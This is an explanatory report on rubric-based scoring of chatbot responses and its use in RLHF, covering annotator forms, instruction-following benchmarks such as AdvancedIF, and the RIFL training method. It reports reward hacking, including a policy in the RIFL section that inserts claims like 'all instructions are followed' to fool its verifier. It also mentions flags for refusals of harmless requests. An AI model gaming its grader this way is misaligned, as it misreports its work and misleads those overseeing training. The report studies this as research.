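# Rubric scoring of AI assistant responses and its use as preference data in RLHF

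## What is a scoring rubric, and where do ratings enter a chatbot's training?

A scoring rubric is a written set of criteria for judging a piece of work, often with a description of what earns each score. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and companies that build AI chatbots use them to judge responses. Someone reads a chatbot's response, checks it against criteria such as accuracy, safety and whether it did what the user asked, and records the result. Developers can use these results to report how good the chatbot is, or to train it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that adjusts the chatbot to produce more of the kind of response that people judged to be good.

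### Why predicting text is not enough

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text one token (a small piece of text) at a time. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents, many of them from the web. This makes it good at imitating documents, which is not quite what a user wants. If a user types "Write my landlord a two-paragraph letter asking for the heater to be repaired by Friday," the letter is one plausible continuation, but so is a second writing exercise or a forum reply from someone describing their own landlord.

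OpenAI researchers described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They argued that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Making the model bigger does not remove the difference.

Next-token training compares each prediction with the token that came next in an existing document. This comparison doesn't measure properties of the finished letter, such as whether it mentions Friday, keeps to two paragraphs and stays civil. Developers can't easily write a formula that measures them either. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that human judgments are collected because nobody can state precisely what people want from a response, but people find it much easier to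 tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

### RLHF in order

The InstructGPT project is old for this field, but OpenAI published more detail about it than most companies do, covering the whole training sequence. OpenAI started with GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, and hired about 40 contractors. This report calls such people annotators; they are also called labelers, raters and AI trainers.

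The annotators first wrote the response that a good assistant ought to give to each of about 13,000 prompts (the texts users submit), and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The resulting model behaved recognisably like an assistant and was the starting point for all the later stages.

Next, the researchers had their models generate several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and annotators ranked between four and nine of them from best to worst. Because the annotators were judging text that a model had written, their rankings covered mistakes the model really made, whereas an example answer can only show what to do.

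The researchers then trained a reward model on those orderings. A reward model is a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number for the response's quality. Training uses a formula called the Bradley–Terry model to adjust the reward model until the responses that annotators preferred tend to get higher numbers. The reward model can then score any number of responses that no human has seen.

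The last stage was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. The model in training, called the policy, generated responses to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each response, and the training algorithm shifted the policy towards responses that scored well.

At every token, the researchers also subtracted a penalty that grew as the policy's choices became less like those of the starting model. The reward model only approximates the annotators' preferences, and it learned that approximation from a limited set of responses. A policy that moves far from those responses may produce text that scores high without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. The penalty keeps the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are still meaningful.

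Developers can repeat the judging, reward-model and reinforcement stages, collecting new judgments on the newest policy each time. Lambert considers this important in practice because models write differently, and judgments of one model's output transfer imperfectly to another's.

Ouyang and colleagues found a large effect in 2022. Annotators preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

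Developers have since added other sources of reward. For mathematics and code, they often check answers automatically instead of using a learned judge, for instance by running a program against test cases. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that this works only where a clear-cut check exists. No automatic test can determine whether a letter to a landlord is good, and the same is true of much medical advice, creative writing and everyday conversation. Human judgments and rubrics matter most for these tasks.

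### Ratings, rankings and preference pairs

Annotators can record a judgment in several forms, and the form affects how training can use it. A rating is a score for one response on its own, such as 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. A ranking puts two or more responses to the same prompt in order. A preference pair is the smallest ranking, consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label that marks the better one. A ranking of four responses contains six such pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

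Many annotation forms also record preference strength, which is how much better the preferred response was. Lambert gives the example of a five-point comparison scale on which 1 means that response A is much better than B, 3 is a tie, and 5 means that B is much better than A. This is easy to confuse with a five-point rating scale, where the annotator also enters a single digit but a 1 means that the response is bad.

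A preference pair also does not record absolute quality. If both letters to the landlord omit the deadline and one of them is rude as well, the polite one is recorded as "chosen" even though it failed at the task. The reward model can still learn from this pair that politeness is better than rudeness. Ratings would have shown that both letters were poor, at least if the annotator used the scale consistently. Developers can turn ratings into pairs by comparing the scores, but they cannot recover the ratings from the pairs. Even so, they commonly train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary information.

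### One score or several, one rubric or thousands

An annotator could pick the better letter on instinct, without a rubric. A rubric spells out what "better" should mean. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines it as a structured set of criteria that specifies what counts as each level of performance. Each criterion covers one quality, such as correctness, completeness, clarity or safety.

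The simplest method is to give the letter a single overall score, such as 5 out of 7. Education researchers call this holistic scoring. Analytic scoring gives each criterion its own score, so the same letter might get 4 out of 4 for following instructions and 1 out of 4 for tone. In *The Rules of the Game*, a survey from May 2026, Liu, Jin and colleagues consider analytic scoring more useful than holistic scoring for open-ended tasks because it shows where a response failed. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) add a more detailed type called atomic scoring, which turns every criterion into a yes-or-no question, so the person judging decides only whether the response did something, not how well.

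Finer scales are not always better. Shan and Shao point out that yes-or-no items are easy to add up but coarse, and they see described score levels as a middle ground. Real scoring forms mix these types. The form OpenAI's annotators filled in for InstructGPT had an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and eleven yes-or-no flags, including whether the response made things up, gave harmful advice or failed to attempt the right task.

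That form was a general rubric, one that applies the same criteria to every prompt. Two lines from a general rubric might read:

- *Instruction-following (0–4):* 4 if the response does everything the prompt requests; 0 if it ignores the request.
- *Accuracy (0–4):* 4 if the response contains no false statements; 0 if it is mostly false.

A prompt-specific rubric is a checklist for one prompt only. For the landlord letter it could include:

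- Asks for the heater to be repaired by Friday (yes/no).
- Has exactly two paragraphs (yes/no).

An annotator using the general version must work out what "everything the prompt requests" means for each prompt, whereas the writer of the prompt-specific version has already done that work. Some rubrics fall in between, such as one for all medical questions. Shan and Shao therefore treat broad principles and single-prompt checklists as the same kind of thing at different levels of specificity.

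There is some evidence that more specific rubrics help. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that AI judges (language models that score responses in place of people) distinguished good responses from bad ones better with human-written rubrics for the particular prompt than with coarser rubrics or none. It is unclear from this result whether human annotators benefit equally. Having people write a new rubric for every prompt is also expensive. When models wrote the rubrics without further help, the criteria were broadly sensible but tended to be generic and underspecified. Giving the models rubrics from similar prompts improved the results, but they still fell short of human-written rubrics.

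*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a growing shift from fixed rubrics to prompt-specific ones generated by models. A much-cited example is *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which gives each prompt its own list of weighted yes-or-no items. According to Wolfe, a language model used a reference answer to write seven to 20 items per prompt and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

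### Who judges, and what the scores are for

A workforce of forty contractors would be tiny today. OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, according to *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), which also reports that several lost the work for having AI do it. A dataset of "human" judgments may therefore include judgments made by AI. Leaked documents described in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) show people reading real users' ChatGPT conversations, some with sensitive personal details, to improve the models.

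Specialist subjects require experts, so physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test of how chatbots handle medical conversations. Each conversation has its own criteria. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. AI judges can apply a rubric to far more responses than people could read. In HealthBench, a language model decides whether a response meets the physicians' criteria.

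Developers can use the same scores to train a model or to evaluate it, so they can compare versions or decide whether one is fit to release. Ouyang and colleagues used different data for each purpose. They trained the reward model on rankings, and used 1-to-7 ratings and yes-or-no flags to evaluate the finished models on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. In that evaluation, on tasks where the response should have used only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

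The researchers also changed which criteria took priority when they conflicted, as when a user requested something harmful. Annotators put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers said that the evaluation reflected what they really cared about, and that building those priorities into training required design decisions they were leaving for later. So a chatbot may have been trained on a different standard from the one in its published evaluation rubric.

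### Many judgments, one number

A rubric rates a response on many criteria, but the standard form of reinforcement learning needs one number, the reward. The algorithm uses the reward to make a response more or less likely. If a response scores well on one criterion and badly on another, a person or a program has to decide how those scores combine into one reward.

Suppose an annotator scores two letters to the landlord from 0 to 4 on following instructions and on tone. Letter A gets 4 for instructions and 1 for tone, while letter B gets 2 and 3, so both average 2.5. If instruction-following counts double, A scores higher, at 3 to about 2.3. If tone counts double instead, B scores higher, at about 2.7 to 2. The annotator's scores are the same in both cases, so the weights alone determine which letter the chatbot learns to favor.

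Developers can set such weights openly, which lets others inspect and dispute them, although Wolfe warns that the weights need tuning and can be fragile. They can also give an AI judge the whole rubric and have it return one overall score. Liu and colleagues note that this is simpler and may be cheaper, but nobody can then see how much each criterion contributed. In classic RLHF, an annotator weighs the criteria while reading both letters and picks one. If the annotator picks A, the preference pair records the choice but not the reason, so the reward model has to infer from thousands of other pairs whether A won on content or in spite of its tone.

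Collecting a separate preference for every criterion would preserve the reasons for raters' choices. But developers would have to gather more data, maintain a reward model for each criterion, and still combine the models' outputs into a single reward before training the policy.

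## What does an annotator do, step by step?

How much of an annotator's reasoning reaches the training data depends on the form they fill in. Companies rarely publish these forms, but two older ones are public in enough detail to follow from start to finish. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT team published screenshots of its form and an excerpt of its instructions. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) includes the guidelines for a dataset of rated responses released by the chip maker NVIDIA, with a description of every score level.

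### The InstructGPT form

An annotator working on InstructGPT saw a user's prompt and one model response, and had to decide what the user wanted before scoring the response. This was not always obvious, because some users gave no instruction. They might type the opening of a story about a wise frog for the model to continue, or paste in several film reviews marked positive or negative, followed by an unmarked one for the model to classify. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to infer the task in such cases and to skip a prompt if its purpose was very unclear. They acknowledged that annotators, who had not written the prompts, might misjudge what a user meant.

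Next came the overall quality score. On the screen, 1 meant worst and 7 meant best, with no labels for the five scores in between. Below the score was a list of yes-or-no flags. The list changed during the project, but the published version has eleven:

- Four concern the task: whether the response failed to follow the correct instruction, whether it satisfied a constraint in the prompt, whether it made things up, and whether it was inappropriate for a customer assistant.
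- Five concern harm: sexual content, violent content, harmful advice, denigration of a protected class, and encouraging (or failing to discourage) violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm.
- Two concern stance: whether the response expressed an opinion or a moral judgment.

A "yes" is not always a fault. Satisfying a constraint is good, and an opinion may be exactly what the user requested.

Earlier in the project, annotators also marked whether a response was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped that question because it made annotators speculate about how someone would use the text. The narrower flags avoid most of this guesswork, since an annotator can see that a response contains violence without knowing who will read it. But annotators applied most of the flags so rarely that the researchers couldn't find statistically significant differences between their models.

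After scoring every response separately, the annotator moved to a second page and ranked them all from 1 (best) downwards. The researchers encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. For borderline cases, they suggested asking which response the annotator would rather receive from a customer assistant.

The reward model learned only from the rankings, so the flags could affect it only by making annotators look for specific faults in each response before ranking it.

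### The HelpSteer2 guidelines

NVIDIA recruited about 1,000 annotators in the United States through the data-labelling company Scale AI. Each task contained a prompt and two responses, which the annotator rated one after the other. NVIDIA's previous dataset had used four responses per prompt, and Wang and colleagues cut the number to reduce the mental load. They also found that rating two responses in sequence helped annotators use the scale consistently. An annotator who thinks one response is much better can make sure the two scores are far apart.

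The first decision was whether to rate the task at all. Annotators flagged and skipped a prompt if it:

- contained personal information, such as a name, address or email;
- required fluency in a language other than English;
- required them to write or understand more than trivial code;
- asked about the assistant's own identity, license or characteristics.

The guidelines include examples of borderline cases. "Can you speak French?" is a valid task because the model can answer in English. A question about the main differences between Python and C++ is also valid because it requires knowledge of programming but no code. These exclusions limit what a reward model can learn from the ratings. For example, a reward model trained only on this data learns little about what makes a program good, because the data contains very little code.

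If the task was valid, the annotator scored each response on five scales from 0 to 4 and gave it a pass or fail for safety. The first scale, helpfulness, served as the overall quality rating. In paraphrase, its levels are:

- **4:** extremely helpful, and fully in the spirit of the request.
- **3:** mostly what the user wanted, with some room for improvement.
- **2:** helpful in part, but the response misses the user's overall goal in some way.
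- **1:** almost no help, though the user could still get something out of it.
- **0:** no help at all, because the response misses the point of the request.

Correctness covers both truth and completeness. A response gets a 4 if it contains no false information and omits no necessary detail. It gets a 3 if it has small omissions but no misinformation, and a 2 if it mixes correct and incorrect information. It gets a 0 if it is entirely wrong or attempts the wrong task.

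Because this scale combines two qualities, a low score alone doesn't show whether the response was false or merely incomplete. The annotator can supply some of that detail by ticking checkboxes for incorrect information, irrelevant information or missing key information. A fourth box concerns false premises, but the guidelines define it in two ways. In the overview, the annotator ticks it if the response fails to address a mistake in the prompt. In the detailed instructions, the annotator ticks it if the prompt is based on a false premise, which could be true even when the response corrects the mistake. Two careful annotators who agree about a response could therefore fill in this box differently.

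The annotator also rates their confidence in the correctness score as very confident, somewhat confident or unsure. "Unsure" means the annotator could not verify key information.

Coherence, the third scale, measures whether a response is clear, consistent and easy to follow. It has its own checkboxes for repetition, changes of style and contradictions.

The last two scales, complexity and verbosity, describe a response without grading it. For complexity, 0 means language a child can understand and 4 means the vocabulary of an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer. A cardiologist might want a 4 in answer to a question about heart rhythms, but the same response would be useless to a child.

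The annotator scores verbosity from 0 (as brief as possible) to 4 (lengthy and full of extra detail), relative to what the prompt calls for. For a yes-or-no question, "yes" alone is succinct, and adding a restatement and an explanation makes the response verbose. Two responses of equal length can get different scores if their prompts call for different amounts of detail. The scale doesn't measure quality, so a wrong answer can be succinct.

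Recording length separately can help in training. Longer responses are often more helpful, so a reward model trained only on overall preferences may give responses higher scores just for being long. Wang and colleagues trained their reward models to predict verbosity as a separate score, to help distinguish it from quality.

The finished ratings suggest that annotators largely separated describing a response from grading it. Correlation measures how closely two scores move together, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, and complexity 0.18. Length may still have mattered for individual prompts, since a response can be too long for one and too short for another, and these effects may cancel out. Correctness had a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness, so although annotators scored the two separately,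 the second score added little information to the first for most responses.

The guidelines also contain sample ratings. One prompt quotes a paragraph about a song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, "Yes or No?" The response "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, while a response that says in a full sentence that there are no religious comments gets 3. Both get 4 for correctness, but the second does not follow the answer format the user specified.

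Another prompt asks for ways to prevent and treat eczema. One response blames the condition on a tainted soul and recommends spiritual guidance. It gets 0 for correctness and fails on safety, but it gets 3 for coherence because it is easy to follow.

Other rules cover cases where an annotator might not know what to reward. If a task requires internet access that the model may lack, a response that declines should score higher than one that invents facts. In a multi-turn conversation, the annotator judges only the final reply. If the user's request is unclear, the best reply may be a clarifying question.

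### One prompt, two responses and three annotators

An invented example shows how these instructions work in practice. A user asks a chatbot to explain why the sky is blue to a ten-year-old, in at most 80 words and without using the word "wavelength". Response A gives the correct explanation, that air scatters blue light more strongly than red, but takes 120 words. Response B takes 60 words and says that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea. Neither uses the forbidden word. Three annotators give these helpfulness ratings on the 0-to-4 scale:

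| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Annotator 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Annotator 3 | 2 | 1 |

The task is valid under the HelpSteer2 rules because it involves no personal information, foreign language, code or question about the assistant. Annotator 1 reads A and finds it accurate and suitable for a child, but 50% longer than the user allowed. This fits the description of a 3 for helpfulness, which is mostly what the user wanted with room for improvement. The annotator might also give A a 4 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 1 for complexity and 3 for verbosity, and pass it for safety.

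Annotator 3 takes the word limit more seriously. Perhaps the text has to fit on a classroom poster, and 120 words would be too long. They decide that A partly misses the user's goal and give it a 2. The written levels support both readings because they don't specify how much breaking a word limit should lower the score.

Response B follows every explicit instruction but gives the child a false explanation. Annotators 1 and 3 give it a 1, and Annotator 2 gives it a 2, perhaps because it keeps to the requested length and tone. All three can tick the box for incorrect information, and B might still get a 4 for coherence, because a false explanation can be clear.

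The HelpSteer2 form therefore has a box for B's main fault but none for A's. An annotator can lower A's helpfulness score or raise its verbosity score, but neither score shows that the response broke a limit the user set. InstructGPT's flag for satisfying a constraint would record A's fault. Its flag for made-up information fits B less well, because Ouyang and colleagues reported it only for tasks, such as summarising an article, where the response should use only information in the prompt. B's error would lower its overall score and rank, but no flag is clearly meant for it.

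### What is known of current practice

The most detailed recent account of rating work for a leading laboratory comes from the leaked Project Lily documents, which Cox described for the news site 404 Media in September 2026. Hundreds of contractors on the project rate ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, which may include a whole conversation. Some tasks also show a summary of what the user has done with the chatbot before and, in some cases, where the user may live.

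The contractor then summarises what the user seems to be asking for, and finally rates and critiques a set of responses. InstructGPT's annotators also had to infer what the user wanted, but its published form had no step for writing this down. With a written summary, a reviewer could see whether an odd rating came from misreading the prompt. The critique also records some of the reasoning behind the score.

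One of the project's instruction guides says an excellent response shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives accurate help and has a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. According to Cox, contractors also train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (prone to flattering users or agreeing too readily) and to avoid presenting itself as human.

These criteria are subtler than many of the older ones. In 2022, OpenAI needed to know whether a response had attempted the right task at all. By 2024, responses in HelpSteer2 averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, so the scale no longer separated good models from bad ones very well. As models stop making basic mistakes, annotators can spend more time on manner. But judging whether a response is "appropriately warm" depends much more on personal taste than judging whether it contradicts itself.

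NVIDIA's annotators skipped any prompt that contained personal information. For Project Lily, OpenAI first runs conversations through a model designed to remove such information, but acknowledges that this filter makes mistakes. Contractors have written instructions to escalate tasks that still contain personal information or raise potential safety concerns.

In a follow-up the next week, Cox reported that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the others' work. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies admitted to sometimes choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one. These answers look the same as considered ones on a form that records only the choice.

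The work can vary a lot between guidelines. The labeling instructions for *Project Omni*, which are undated and name no client, are for conversations with an AI character. Annotators must include at least two messages outside the character's expertise and at least two intended to trip it up. They compare two responses by choosing one of seven options. Six record which response is better and by how much. "Much better", for instance, means that the annotator would enjoy continuing the conversation with one response while the other has major issues. The seventh records that both are bad, which an ordinary preference pair doesn't show.

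Annotators on Project Omni also score grammar, presentation, language consistency, fluency and overall understandability from 1 to 3. If a response gets a 1 for any of the first four, they are not allowed to prefer it. InstructGPT's annotators, by contrast, could in principle rank a response first whatever score they had given it.

Three more flags cover refusals of harmless requests, preachy responses, and generic responses that could have been written for almost anyone. In the example of preachiness, an active person is thinking of getting a dog, and the assistant begins by questioning whether they are absolutely sure.

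The form has no scale or flag for factual accuracy, so Response B in the sky example could get full marks for language and avoid every flag despite its factual error. An annotator who noticed the error could still prefer A, but would have no criterion for recording why.

The data company Mercor, which supplies contractors who review ChatGPT material, offers its clients a template in its *Example RLHF guidelines*, also undated. In one version, specialists write their own prompts on assigned topics in their field, avoiding yes-or-no questions, which would leave the model little to say. They then rank the responses for helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. They must also explain the ranking in writing, including any trade-off, such as choosing a more accurate response over a less harmful one.

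A sample from a vendor does not show what any particular laboratory uses, and laboratories publish little. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most models came without detailed information about their preference data. Meta, for example, had disclosed that it used more than a million comparisons for Llama 2. For Llama 3, it disclosed only that it used 10 million samples, a total that combined preference data with example answers.

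OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a long public description of how the company's models should behave. It states that OpenAI trains its models to follow these principles and that the public version may not include every detail. It isn't a scoring form, so it doesn't explain how an annotator should score a response that follows one principle and neglects another.

Companies have also been unclear about whose conversations annotators read. InstructGPT's prompts came mainly from customers who saw a recurring notice that OpenAI could use their data for training. More than 95% of NVIDIA's prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people voluntarily shared their ChatGPT conversations. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, for Project Lily, OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their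 chats. OpenAI pointed to a help page only after the story appeared. Anthropic says it uses human review for users who have opted in through their settings, and Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats.

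## How is instruction-following judged?

The HelpSteer2 form had no field for recording that a 120-word explanation of the sky exceeded the user's 80-word limit. A prompt-specific rubric solves this by making the word limit a separate item.

### What counts as an instruction

The most basic instruction is the task itself. Someone who asked for a summary of an article has no use for a review, however good.

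In most prompts, users also specify how to do the task. The research institute Ai2 (2026) gives as examples a three-sentence summary, a rewrite in a casual tone, and an answer that includes one word and avoids another. Users often combine several such requirements, and a response can address the topic but fail to meet one of them.

Users leave some instructions unstated. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A list of beginner's vocabulary would satisfy the literal request, but this user obviously needs something more advanced.

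Instructions from earlier in a conversation can also still apply. If a user asks for only family-friendly songs in a karaoke playlist, that rule still holds several messages later. Finally, the company that runs a chatbot can set rules in a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the conversation starts. These rules might specify the tone, language or maximum length of the chatbot's responses.

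Human annotators sometimes judge all of this on one coarse scale. For the tests in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), they marked whether each response had no, minor or major issues with following explicit and implicit instructions. On a scale from −1 to 1, Microsoft's model differed from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.01, within the margin of error. The same annotators found differences in style and conciseness. Three levels may be too few to separate two strong models on instruction-following, or the models may have been equally good at it.

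### What a program can check

A short program can check some constraints without a judge. IFEval, a widely used test from 2023, contains only constraints of this kind. According to *LIFT* (2026), it has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each. *SEIF* (2026) gives the examples of writing more than 400 words and using a keyword exactly three times. Such a program takes little compute and always returns the same result for the same text.

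IFEval checks only surface features of a response. Mehta and colleagues point out that nonsense can pass a test that forbids commas and the letter "c". *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a degenerate baseline scored 17.55 on IFEval, mostly by meeting formatting constraints, while GPT-2, a real but very old language model, scored 19.72. The same paper cites evidence that IFEval scores can fall by up to 61.8% when researchers reword or reorder the instructions, so a high score may partly reflect familiar phrasing.

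A response can also meet a constraint by coincidence. If a chatbot's explanations usually run to 60 words, staying within an 80-word limit is weak evidence that it took the limit into account. To address this, *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of coding agents, uses a measure that counts only rules that conflict with what the model would do unprompted.

A simple program can't check other constraints, such as whether an explanation suits a ten-year-old or an invitation sounds friendly. Developers often give this work to an AI judge, but *ComplexIF* (2026) warns that the scores can carry the judge's biases. A sensible compromise is to have a program count the words and a judge assess the tone. *LIFT* describes an earlier test, ComplexBench, that combined fixed rules with an AI judge.

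### Splitting a prompt into items

InFoBench, an early test with prompt-specific rubrics, split 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no requirements in 2024. The sky prompt yields four:

| Item | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Explains why the sky is blue | Yes | Yes |
| Has at most 80 words | No | Yes |
| Suits a ten-year-old | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids the word "wavelength" | Yes | Yes |

Response A meets three items and Response B meets all four. B's explanation (that the sky reflects the sea) is false, but it still meets the first item, which covers only whether the response gives an explanation.

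There are two common ways to turn these answers into a score. Let *d* be the number of items, and let *vᵢ* be 1 if the response meets item *i* and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

- Fraction met = (*v₁* + *v₂* + … + *v_d*) / *d*
- All-or-nothing = 1 if every *vᵢ* is 1, and 0 otherwise

Response A scores 0.75 by the first rule and 0 by the second. Response B scores 1 by both, so a policy trained on either score would learn to prefer the false answer.

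Changing the first item to "correctly explains why the sky is blue" helps only a little, because both responses would then meet three of the four items and tie at 0.75 or at 0. Instruction-following can't be the only criterion, because to put A ahead, a developer has to score accuracy separately and give it more weight than the word limit.

The choice between the two rules has a large effect on long checklists. If a model has a 95% chance of meeting each item and its failures are independent, it will meet 95% of the items on a 20-item checklist on average, but it will meet all 20 only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports both an "overall pass rate" for complete successes and a "micro rubric pass rate" for the share of items met. Another option is to set a threshold. In the tax version of Surge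 AI's *DAYJOB*, which tests AI agents on professional work, an attempt passes at 95% of the rubric.

### AdvancedIF

In November 2025, researchers at Meta and two universities built *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a demanding test made from such checklists. Experts recruited through the data company Surge AI wrote all 1,645 prompts and their rubrics by hand. For the multi-turn prompts, an expert first talked with a language model and then wrote the final request in response to the model's replies.

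The expert who wrote each prompt also wrote its rubric, with up to 20 items covering every instruction that applied to the final reply. This reduces guesswork, because the expert knows what they meant by the prompt. Other people then reviewed the rubric over several rounds. The researchers tried to exclude prompts with ambiguous intentions and prompts that mainly tested something other than instruction-following, such as factual knowledge.

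The prompts fall into three categories:

| Category | Prompts | Average items | Average turns | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex single request | 402 | 7.44 | 1.00 | 86.9% | 83.4% |
| Instructions carried over from earlier turns | 736 | 6.08 | 7.69 | 73.9% | 73.3% |
| System prompt | 507 | 9.81 | 11.21 | 72.8% | 67.3% |

Each single request combines at least six instructions, which can concern tone, audience, format, length, spelling or things to leave out. Some instructions apply only under a stated condition. The carried-over category includes editing the right version of a document, recalling a relevant detail that the user doesn't repeat, and ignoring old context after the subject changes. The system prompts set rules for matters such as tone, language, format and safety.

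In one example, a response to a request for hiking trails in the Ozarks was judged on seven items. These included recommending five to eight hikes, ordering them from shortest to longest by time, replacing two trails from the previous reply, and putting each trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header. The response failed the header item because its headers were only bold, but it met the other six.

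That response meets six items out of seven, or 86%, but fails under the all-or-nothing rule. If the expert had written separate items for bold, italic and underlined, the response would have met seven out of nine, or 78%. The fraction therefore depends partly on how finely the expert divides the instructions, whereas the all-or-nothing score stays the same. Mehta and colleagues advise writing items for the smallest *meaningful* unit instead of the smallest possible one.

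He and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini as the AI judge and counted a response as successful only if it met every rubric item. GPT-5 averaged 77.9% across the three categories, Gemini 3 Pro 74.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 68.4%, Claude 4 Sonnet 63.8% and GPT-4.1 62.9%. The researchers kept only prompts on which a model had already failed, so these scores don't show how often the models fail on ordinary requests.

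Microsoft AI reported in June 2026 that MAI-Thinking-1 scored 85 on AdvancedIF and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86. These are scores for individual items, so they can't show an improvement on GPT-5's 77.9%. Human raters also found MAI-Thinking-1 and Sonnet 4.6 about equal at following instructions.

ComplexConstraints, a test that Mehta and colleagues built at Surge, gives a clearer record of progress. It has 75 prompts with 10 to 40 items each, and a response must meet all of them. The best model in early June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 40.4%. By November, GPT-6 Astra led Surge AI's leaderboard with 70.8%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 70.3% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 70.1%. These three scores differ by less than a single prompt is worth, so their order means little, but the rise since June is substantial.

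### RIFL: training on the checklists

He and colleagues also used checklists as a reward, in a method called Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL). As in InstructGPT's training, the algorithm raises the policy's reward while penalising drift from the starting model, but the reward comes from a checklist instead of a reward model trained on preference pairs. The policy was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and the researchers trained two more copies of it, one to write the checklists and one to apply them.

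The researchers trained the first copy, the rubric generator, on several thousand rubrics that experts had written for other prompts. They needed a generator because training uses far more prompts than experts can write rubrics for. To test it, they compared its rubric items with those experts had written for the same prompts, measuring precision (the share of generated items that an expert had also written) and recall (the share of the expert's items that the generator also produced).

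Suppose the generator wrote eight items for the hiking prompt and six of them matched items on the expert's list of seven. Its precision would be 6/8, or 75%, and its recall 6/7, or 86%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.80 here. The real generator's F1 score was 0.790, up from 0.639 before training.

He et al. reported only this combined figure, not precision and recall separately, though the two matter differently for training. Low recall would mean that the policy received no reward for following some of the user's instructions. Low precision could mean that it was rewarded for things the user never requested, although some unmatched items may be reasonable ones that the expert left out.

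The second copy, the rubric verifier, decides whether a response meets each item. Annotators supplied yes-or-no verdicts with written reasons for its training. The model first learned to imitate these verdicts and reasons on about 5,000 prompts. It then judged responses to about 14,000 prompts by itself and earned a reward equal to the share of items on which it agreed with the expert.

The verifier's F1 score against human verdicts rose from 0.515 before training to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second. This is a large improvement, but the verifier still made many mistakes. The judge used for the benchmark scores, o3-mini, did no better, at 0.723.

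The researchers chose the all-or-nothing rule for the reward. They also added two items to every checklist after the policy began inserting claims such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead the verifier. One requires a clean response without odd additions such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires a complete last sentence.

RIFL raised Llama 4 Maverick's average on AdvancedIF from 51.4% to 58.1%. The model also improved from 37.4% to 40.3% on MultiChallenge, a separate test of long conversations. On IFEval, where it already scored 89.9%, it gained only 0.1 points. The researchers then repeated the training with other reward rules:

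| Reward rule | Single request | Carried over | System prompt | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.7% | 51.0% | 42.4% | 51.4% |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
| Fraction met | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |
| Half of each | 55.7% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 55.7% |

All-or-nothing has the best average, but training on the fraction met gave the best result on carried-over instructions. It also made the model worse at single requests than it was before training. The last row contains an error, since its three scores average 52.8%, not 55.7%. With only one result per rule, these uneven results are weak evidence for a general ranking.

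He and colleagues suggest two reasons why the all-or-nothing reward did better. One is that it matches the way the benchmark scores responses. This is plausible, but it would make the advantage partly a product of the test. The other is that the verifier's errors on individual items add more noise to the fraction. This is less convincing, because one wrong verdict on the hiking checklist changes the fraction by a seventh but can change an all-or-nothing reward from 1 to 0.

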